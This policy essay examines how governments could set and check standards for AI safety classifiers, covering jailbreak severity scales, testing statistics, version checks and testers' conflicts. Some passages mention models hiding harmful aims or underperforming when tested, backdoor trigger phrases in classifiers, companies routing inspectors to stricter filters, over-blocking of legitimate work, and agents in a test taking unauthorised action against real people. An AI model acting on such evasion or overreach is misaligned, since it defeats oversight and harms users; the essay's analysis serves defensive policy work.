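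A design rule specifies what a company must build. It might require any chatbot with expert knowledge of viruses to have an input classifier and an output classifier. A performance rule requires a certain score on a test, such as catching 95% of a fixed set of attacks while wrongly blocking no more than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. An outcome rule limits real-world risk. It could require that the risk of the chatbot helping somebody start an epidemic be acceptably low.

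| Rule | How a company could comply and still be unsafe | How a safe company could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Install both classifiers, but set the threshold so high that they block almost nothing | Remove the dangerous knowledge from the model and skip the classifiers |
| Performance | Train the classifier on the test attacks, so that it misses new ones | Offer a model that answers the test questions but knows too little virology to help anyone |
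| Outcome | Underestimate the risk, with no attack yet to prove the estimate wrong | Run an excellent filter but be unable to prove that the remaining risk is small |

Design rules are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that the classifier is there. But they can force companies to keep an old design after a better one exists. If a law in 2025 had required separate input and output classifiers, Anthropic could not have replaced the two with the single exchange classifier that did better against red-teamers a year later.

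Outcome rules come closest to what the public cares about, and the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk is roughly of this kind. But nobody can observe a small risk directly. If a model had a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance that it would go ten years without doing so. Regulators would have to rely on estimates, and the methods for making them are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents a list of open questions based on a review of five research traditions and a workshop with 22 experts.

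A performance rule suits classifiers best because it measures what a classifier is supposed to do, and the company can tell when it has done enough. Officials also need an outcome rule so that they can act against a model that passes the test but turns out to be dangerous.

### The candidates

| Who sets the standard | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest; they see real traffic and real attacks | None | Weeks | Owners and customers |
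| Industry groups | High | Low | Months | Member companies |
| Independent testers | High on attacks, low on ordinary traffic | Fairly high, unless developers pay them | Weeks | Almost nobody |
| Government technical bodies | Good, but they have few staff | High from companies, lower from politicians | Months | Ministers and legislators |
| Formal standards organisations | Depends on who attends | Mixed; companies often send the experts | Years | Members, through fixed procedures |
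| Legislatures | Low | Open to lobbying | Years | Voters |

Developers can move fast. Anthropic released three new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, between 29 April and 8 July 2026. That pace helps when models change every few weeks, but the company can also rewrite any rule that becomes inconvenient. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

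An industry group would at least stop one company from assessing its own work. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, The Information). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but nobody has yet described its enforcement powers.

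The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most brokers must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body with no supervisor would have none of these features, and a developer that disliked the standard could leave. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed new AI regulation.

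李 also reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models. Some people in the industry fear that the new body could become a barrier to entry because the largest companies would write standards that smaller rivals later have to meet. Leaving out open-weight developers is also bad for safety, since attackers can already switch to open-weight models.

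Microsoft, which sells AI itself, wants governments to set the safety and robustness standards, borrowing from industry practice but keeping authority over the requirements. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels within six months. Each level would come with required safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle pathogens.

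Biosafety levels are mostly design rules, such as requirements for airlocks and protective suits. They work because an airlock does much the same job in every laboratory, whereas two classifiers with the same name can have very different error rates. A hazard scale would help decide which models need a strong filter, but each level would also need a test of the filter's performance, which doesn't exist yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them between models.

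Government bodies are not independent of politics either. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 without publishing a standard that the model had failed. A statute could require the technical body to publish the pass marks for its tests and its reasons for changing them, so that officials would find it harder to invent a standard during a dispute.

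Formal standards organisations are too slow to set the pass mark. An international standard typically takes about three years, and Anthropic replaced its whole classifier design in one year. Standards organisations could do more good by standardising how tests are run, because test procedures change less often than the attacks they include. MLCommons (2026), an industry and academic consortium, has started with a method for testing single-message jailbreaks. The method begins with agreed categories of attack, so that two laboratories can get the same result.

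Legislatures should decide which harms justify a filter, but they shouldn't pick its error rates. If citizens have no vote on what is filtered, the state's technical tests can end up enforcing a list of forbidden political questions, as they do in China.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, just after the export controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The June dispute had turned on whether Amazon's finding was serious, and the two sides had no shared way of answering. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, critical. It adds up scores on four axes:

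| Axis | What it measures | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | One technique that works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The model does most of the work |
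| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | The technique is already public |

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale: a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and a standard database attack copied from tutorials (CJS-0).

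Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same finding today would score CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

This is the right way to measure the extra harm from one jailbreak, but the score then depends on the choice of comparison. Amazon's finding would point to a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0, because weaker models matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. If the same technique had also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the rating could have been far higher. Both sides could have used the scale to decide what to test, but they would still have needed to run that test to settle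 the argument.

The moving comparison also means that one company's weak filter lowers the assessed severity of jailbreaks on every other company's models, because a task stops counting as a capability gain once a widely available model will do it. Each company could then cite its competitors' weak filters as a reason not to fix its own. California's SB 53 avoids this by not counting other AI models as public sources, but it can therefore treat help as dangerous even when an attacker could easily get it elsewhere.

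A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, which gives companies a good reason to treat researchers well. It also gives them a reason to keep findings quiet, but secrecy is only partial protection if somebody else can discover the same technique.

There is little harm in a developer drafting the scale by which others will judge it, especially if outsiders can read and criticise the draft. Anthropic asked for comments, opened a channel for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and was working on the rubric with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The rule against lowering a score also limits how far a developer can use its discretion in its own favour.

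The scoring is the bigger problem, because capability gain matters most in a dispute and the developer usually has the best evidence about it. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when his organisation reports a jailbreak, developers listen but dispute its severity, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. If developers did the scoring themselves, they could still dispute severity, but in more precise terms.

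Someone else could do the scoring, such as the central body proposed in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). That body would receive standard reports of flaws and pass them to every affected company. The paper notes that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that several share. Because the body would see how the same jailbreak worked on different models, it would be well placed to judge what any one model added.

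Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with two decades of scoring ordinary software flaws. CVSS, the usual scale, measures how bad a flaw is. Security teams found that they couldn't decide which flaws to fix first from severity alone, so specialists added EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and SSVC, a guide for deciding how to respond. Jailbreak scores will probably need something similar. Officials and a company could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about whether the model should stay online during the repair.

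In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are so close to Anthropic's that the proposal probably grew out of the July draft. A scale run by a group is better than one run by a single company, because competitors have some reason to object if one of them scores itself too leniently. But all of them would benefit from a scale that tended to produce low scores, and neither version is legally binding.

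### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI took a different approach in July. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires only that a model use defences other developers already run to resist attacks that are easy to find. No known or readily discoverable version of those attacks should reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

The standard leaves open the hardest question, which is how much security is enough. Timm and colleagues consider that question complex, because attackers look for the weakest point and a full answer would need detailed modelling of the risks. They argue that a minimum is much easier to justify. A company that fails to meet it can't claim that compliance was impossible, since competitors have met it with methods they have described publicly. The minimum also rises as the industry improves.

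A pass is much weaker evidence about a model's security than a failure. Timm and colleagues say explicitly that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Their 67 building blocks for attacks combine into more than 100 million variants, but they left out attacks that adapt to a particular model. One method they excluded came from the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, and CNAS (2026), a think tank, describes it as the strongest of its kind. A model could therefore pass the Minimal Standard in July and still be vulnerable to an attack that had existed for five months.

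The cut-off leaves another gap. A jailbreak counts as universal only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain, so a model could be vulnerable to 200 attacks that each work on 70% of requests and still have no universal jailbreaks. An attacker would do nearly as well with any of those attacks as with a universal one. The standard also concerns only successful attacks, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass that part easily.

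FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, and to add adaptive attacks in later versions. Developers have mixed reasons to accept the standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures in FAR.AI's tests, so their makers lose nothing by endorsing it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objects that jailbreaks differ in severity. A severity scale like Anthropic's would partly answer this objection by distinguishing an attack that gets a model to repeat a textbook from one that gets it to design a weapon.

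FAR.AI is more independent than a developer, but it tests models before release for many of the companies it ranks. That work gives it access and expertise, but also some reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It still published results that embarrassed Google and xAI, which counts in its favour. Another tester, Gray Swan, keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. That makes its scores harder to game, but a company can't tell in advance what it has to pass. A regulator could publish the types of attack and the pass mark while keeping the prompts secret.

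### Where to draw the line in dual-use work

A classifier's error rate can't be calculated until someone has labelled the test requests as harmful or harmless. Answering a request to find flaws in code is a miss if the request is labelled harmful, while blocking it is a false positive if it is labelled harmless. The same classifier can therefore pass or fail depending on how the requests are labelled, even if it blocks exactly the same ones.

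There are three main ways to make that decision. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for judging a request by its content, which it says would remove inconsistencies in how leading models behave and let organisations adjust how much risk they accept. The advantage is that nobody can get a better answer by claiming to be a penetration tester, but a real penetration tester gets the same refusal as a criminal for the same request.

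Under trusted access, what is allowed depends on who is asking. Anthropic's rule for finding vulnerabilities is instead meant to allow searches for flaws that widely available models can find and to block searches for flaws that are harder to find.

Anthropic defends the permissive half of this rule by arguing, as security professionals have long held, that defenders gain more from learning about flaws than attackers do. It also quotes the US government's position that disclosing a new flaw responsibly is nearly always in the national interest. But it concedes that attackers sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or from the patches themselves. Who gains more therefore depends partly on how quickly people install patches, which a classifier doesn't affect. A hospital running ten-year-old software may be worse off when everyone can find its flaws, even if a software company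 is better off.

A threshold that depends on what other models can do also makes poor law unless somebody announces where it is. A developer that had been complying could suddenly be blocking too much because a competitor released a better model. The regulator could solve this by publishing a list of tasks that it treats as available elsewhere and updating it every three months, so that companies have a fixed target between updates.

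Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a major risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds and developing safeguards for these threats can be challenging. Better measurement would help with part of the problem, but someone must still judge how much defensive work is worth losing to prevent one attack, and security engineers have no special authority to make that judgement for everyone else.

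### Should the rule limit false positives?

A standard that limits only how many harmful requests a filter misses rewards a company for blocking everything that looks suspicious. Officials have little reason to object, because the public will blame them for an attack that a filter let through, but hardly anyone will blame them if a filter delays a new drug by two years. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards against national-security risks, assumes that an ideal safeguard stops hostile users without making the model less useful. A standard should measure both safety and usefulness, as China's does by limiting wrongful refusals to 5%.

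A single overall limit on false positives would not protect specialists. In a service with 10 million exchanges, a maximum false positive rate of 0.1% allows about 10,000 wrong blocks. If biologists send 5,000 of those exchanges, all harmless, the company could block every one and reach only half the limit. The rule would need a separate limit for harmless questions in each field the filter covers. These limits would have to be looser than the overall one, because harmless questions in those fields are harder to tell from dangerous ones.

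The strongest objection is that the limit on false positives can conflict with the limit on misses. Under a strict limit on false positives, Anthropic would have had to delay Fable 5 for everybody, including people who never ask about biology, until it had a more precise biology classifier. A sensible rule would let a company exceed the false-positive limit for a few months after launch, provided it published its false-positive rate and offered a fallback. The limit on misses should take priority when the danger is a pathogen that could kill thousands of people.

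In the United States, a law against refusing too often could also amount to compelled speech, if courts treat a developer's choices about what its model may answer as protected speech. Congress could avoid most of this problem by limiting the regulator instead of the developer. For example, it could bar the regulator from requiring a miss rate so low that the best available classifiers can reach it only by blocking more than 2% of ordinary biology questions. A more cautious company could still block as much as it liked, and its customers could decide whether to accept that.

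Either version would have to count the harmless questions that a company blocks deliberately as a safety margin. Otherwise, the company could meet any limit on false positives by declaring that it had meant to block those questions.

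## How can a government check that a classifier meets the standard?

Inspectors can fairly easily check whether a classifier blocks the requests it should, because anyone who sends a request can see whether an answer comes back. They have a harder time confirming that the version they tested is the one protecting every customer, and that it still works a month later. The American and British bodies with the most experience of testing classifiers can test them only if companies agree.

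Take a rule that a company's classifier must catch at least 99% of harmful biology requests. An inspector has to establish that the classifier reaches that rate, that the company is running the same version, that it covers every product and customer it should, and that updates haven't weakened it. No single method can establish all of this:

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
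| Company documents | Learning the design, the threshold and who is exempt | The company decides what to measure and report |
| Tests through the public interface | Seeing what an ordinary user gets | Covers only the tester's own accounts |
| Access to scores and internals | Finding weaknesses quickly | The company may supply a version that it doesn't run |
| Sampled logs | Checking decisions on real traffic | Exposes users' conversations |
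| Continuous testing | Noticing that an update made the filter worse | The company may learn to recognise the tests |
| Hardware-backed proof | Confirming which version is running | No evidence of how well that version works |

### How many tests are enough?

If a classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it catches n randomly chosen ones in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier misses nothing in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of catching all n. This limit is about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of 299 catches in a row is 4.95%, so it takes 299 tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

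| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Good classifiers would often fail the smallest possible test, which uses 299 requests and allows no misses. A classifier that misses only 0.5% of requests, half of what the rule permits, would pass just 22% of the time. With 3,000 requests and up to 20 misses allowed, it would pass about 92% of the time, and a classifier that missed 1% would still usually fail.

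Grading errors also weaken the result. If a grader overlooks a third of successful jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did in biology, 299 tests in which the grader found no jailbreak would show only that the miss rate was below about 1.5%.

These limits apply only to requests drawn at random from the same collection as the test, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the classifier, a random test of 299 wordings will almost certainly miss it, and even a test of 30,000 will miss it about three times in four. An attacker who discovers that wording can use it every time.

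Inspectors therefore also need skilled people to attack the classifier, and they need to record how long the attacks take. If red-teamers work for H hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/H per hour on their discovery rate. If they found none in 1,000 hours, that would suggest that similar red-teamers need at least 333 hours on average to find one. This estimate assumes a steady chance of success, and someone with a new technique might need only a few hours.

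### Testing that continues after approval

Companies may change a classifier or the model behind it every few weeks, so one approval doesn't last long. But ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when inspectors keep checking the results. If inspectors run such a test after every request and stop as soon as it indicates a failure, they will eventually fail a classifier that exactly meets the standard, by chance.

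Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. Applied to the biology rule, the inspector starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the classifier catches only 90% of harmful requests, not 99%. Each result multiplies the stake:

- After a miss: 0.10 / 0.01 = 10
- After a catch: 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

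If the classifier misses 1%, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The inspector can therefore stop testing and fail the classifier as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of failing one that meets the standard. Two misses in the first 18 tests would be enough to bring the stake to 20.

The inspector can also use earlier results to choose which kind of request to try next. Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. An inspector could use the same method to find subjects or languages in which a filter performs badly.

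The simple bet would be slow to reveal that a classifier had got worse after a good start. A hundred catches in a row would shrink the stake to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, and the stake would need several misses to recover. The researchers therefore split the stake among bets that start at different times, so that one starting just before a bad update can still succeed.

Under this method, passing a classifier takes longer than failing one because the inspector can't declare a pass until a set number of tests is complete. Even then, the pass means little if the inspector searched in the wrong places. In simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a real weakness. The method also tests only for weaknesses that affect a minimum share of inputs, which was 5% in the experiments. One bad wording in 100,000 is far below that, so continuous auditing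 can't replace red-teaming.

### Is the tested version the one in use?

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company could similarly send requests from known inspectors to a stricter classifier. The classifier in use could also differ from the one tested without any intent to deceive, for example if engineers raised the threshold after the test because customers complained.

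The easiest safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the classifier's files that changes if the files change. It should also cover the threshold and the surrounding software, since Anthropic found that bugs in that software could let attacks through. But a company could report the right fingerprint while running something else.

Inspectors can check from outside the company whether it has replaced the approved classifier by resending requests whose results they recorded at approval. Requests that scored close to the threshold work best, because two versions will give the same result on almost everything else. If the versions differ on 2% of borderline requests, inspectors need to resend 149 of those requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. If the versions differ on one ordinary request in 10,000, inspectors need to resend about 30,000 ordinary requests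 for the same chance. A changed result may come from the main model's own refusal training instead of the classifier, although the two are easier to tell apart when a service labels classifier blocks, as Anthropic's does for businesses.

Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, and sign a statement identifying the program. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider enclaves practical today for work on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They say enclaves require too much extra computation to be practical for models above about 400 billion parameters.

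A small, separate classifier would fit easily in an enclave. A probe is harder to verify because it reads the main model's activations. To prove that the right probe checked an answer, the company would also have to prove which main model produced the activations, and the most capable models may be too large for an enclave. The signed statement also applies only to the machine that signed it, so a company could run the approved classifier on some servers and leave it off others.

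### Does it cover every customer?

A company may offer the same model through its own app, a service for software developers, cloud providers, and special versions for governments or vetted specialists. Inspectors need a full list of these routes and of every exemption. They can then open an account on every public route and send the same requests through each.

Test accounts cannot reveal exemptions on other people's accounts. If 0.5% of business customers had no filter, checking 100 customers at random would find at least one of them about 39% of the time. It would take 598 checks to be 95% sure of finding one.

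Comparing totals is more efficient. If a service produced 10 million answers last month according to billing records, but the classifier scored only 9.95 million, 50,000 answers bypassed it. The inspector can ask which customers received those answers and whether the rules allowed the bypass, without reading any conversations. The comparison is only as reliable as the two counts, so they should come from separate systems that the company can't easily adjust to match.

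### Logs and privacy

Logs are the best evidence of how a classifier affects real users. An inspector can estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of its blocks are mistaken by reading only about 400 randomly chosen blocked exchanges, however large the service is.

Measuring misses this way is impractical, because at a base rate of one in 100,000 an inspector would have to read about 30 million exchanges to find 299 harmful ones. A second classifier could flag suspicious exchanges for the inspector to read, but the inspector would never see the harmful exchanges that both classifiers missed.

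Even 400 exchanges could include a patient's symptoms or a company's unreleased code. Removing names gives limited protection, because people often identify themselves in what they write. Most blocks on an ordinary service are mistakes, so most people whose conversations an inspector read would have done nothing wrong. A biologist might reasonably stop using a service if one mistaken block could let a government official read an unpublished idea or a suspicious-looking question.

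Inspectors could instead run their own marking program in a secure enclave at the company and take away only the totals. This protects users better, but nobody could settle a disputed judgement by reading the text. Alternatively, independent reviewers could read a small sample of conversations on the company's premises, under a law that stops them from passing anything to the police unless somebody's life is in immediate danger. Neither option covers customers whose contracts prevent the company from keeping their conversations. For them, inspectors must rely on counts and test accounts.

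### What behaviour cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now demand proof of things that no behavioural test can establish. For example, a model that hides a harmful aim whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model with no such aim, so no number of tests can tell them apart. None of the seven laws and guidelines they examined in detail, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, gave outside testers enough access to verify everything it asked developers to show.

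They also want developers to supply evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to score well on the probe without making it safer.

Their argument doesn't undermine most claims about filters. The claim that a classifier blocks 99% of a certain kind of request is a narrow one about behaviour, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for such claims. A classifier that only scores text is also unlikely to have hidden aims. The more likely problem is that the company treats inspectors differently from other users, which version checks can help detect.

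Testing can't verify compliance with a rule that requires proof that something is absent. It can't show that a classifier has no universal jailbreak, only that particular people failed to find one with a particular amount of effort. It also can't rule out a backdoor. Someone who tampered with the training data could teach a classifier to allow any request containing a secret phrase, and an inspector would be very unlikely to guess the phrase. A law could instead require, for example, that approved testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours.

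Hidden behaviour also matters when officials decide which models need a classifier. A model that deliberately did badly on a virology test might seem too weak in biology to need one. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study of ten methods for detecting such underperformance. Until such methods are reliable, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score.

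### The American and British testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right way to learn what a model can do, and so whether it needs a strong filter, but it doesn't show how well the filter works. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the government had not disclosed the details of its agreements with companies.

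CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tested classifiers directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. Testers received early versions of the classifiers, models with different levels of protection, documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores, which show whether a failed attack was close to working. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and one led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching them.

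With so much help, testers can probably find a jailbreak much faster than an outsider could. Their results therefore help identify what needs repair, but they are a poor guide to how long a real attacker would take. To learn both, an inspector would need one team with full access and another with only an ordinary account.

The British institute had similar access to OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes that included retraining classifiers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

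Reports differ on how much the testers know about training. CyberScoop says companies gave government researchers access to training data, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the institute's researchers get no information about how leading models are trained. Both could be right if the data the companies shared was for training the classifiers rather than the main models.

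Neither body can force a company to submit a model, and their resources differ widely. The Star reports that the British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI, which the US government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also had no permanent leader in November.

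In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It released no error rates from its tests of Claude Fable 5's filters, for example. The British institute publishes often, including evaluations of named models' hacking abilities, but it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Publishing a filter's miss rate, or the number of hours testers needed to get past it, would help the public judge the filter without helping attackers much, so there is less reason to keep those figures secret than the details of a jailbreak that still works.

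Testing can also create risks. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security. A government that requires companies to hand over unfiltered models should hold its inspectors to strict security rules too.

### Secret questions and conflicts of interest

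Test questions are no longer fully secret once an inspector sends them to a company's servers. Inspectors can use ordinary-looking accounts to make the questions harder to spot, and write new ones for each round. They can also run the test in an enclave whose contents the company can't read, or use a power like the European Commission's to have the company switch off logging.

The rules of the test, by contrast, should be public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". If the pass mark is secret, the public can't tell what a pass means, and a rejected company can't easily show that officials treated it differently from its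 competitors.

Seth and Sankarapu propose some protections for a pilot scheme. An independent body could set minimum pass marks, which the company and its tester could raise but not lower. The tester would have a fixed computing budget, so it couldn't keep searching until it got the result it wanted, and would have to publish the result whether the company passed or failed. These rules would suit classifier tests just as well, and would matter most where a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which could happen under Illinois's audit law.

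Government testers have conflicts of interest too. The British institute hires from AI companies and pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, while some could earn millions at a developer. Staff may therefore hope to work later for a company they are testing. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, removed his conflict by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. But the institute still relies on companies for access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

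CAISI's conflict comes partly from its job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks both testing American models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could change or suppress CAISI's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, so a legal duty to publish results would still be needed even if CAISI's budget grew.

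### After a failed test

If a classifier misses one request in a test of 299, the result doesn't establish whether it meets the 99% standard. A classifier that missed exactly 1% of requests would miss about three in a test of that size. The sensible response is more testing, which takes days at most if a program can send and mark the requests.

If the failure is clear, the response should depend on what the classifier lets through. A company might have a month to fix a classifier that allows simple exploits, but only hours to protect users if it allows usable instructions for growing a pathogen. The company could lower the blocking threshold, send all biology questions to a weaker model, or limit the strong model to verified users while it retrains the classifier. Officials would need to take the model offline only if none of these measures worked or the company refused to use them.

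The retest should use new questions. It should also measure false positives as well as misses, because the quickest way to reduce misses is to block more of everything. The inspector should then publish both error rates but not the details of the attack.

At present, fixing the flaws that government tests find is mostly voluntary, but developers often do it. Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. For child abuse images, the AI Security Institute and the child-protection group Thorn have written a protocol on how developers should act on test results.

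A company that refused to repair its classifier would be a harder case. CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so it can't order a repair or set a deadline. The Commerce Department could again restrict the whole model through export controls, but this would cut off every user over a fault that lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking might contain. A law that let the tester order a repair, and let the company get a retest and appeal, would allow officials to act earlier and do less damage.
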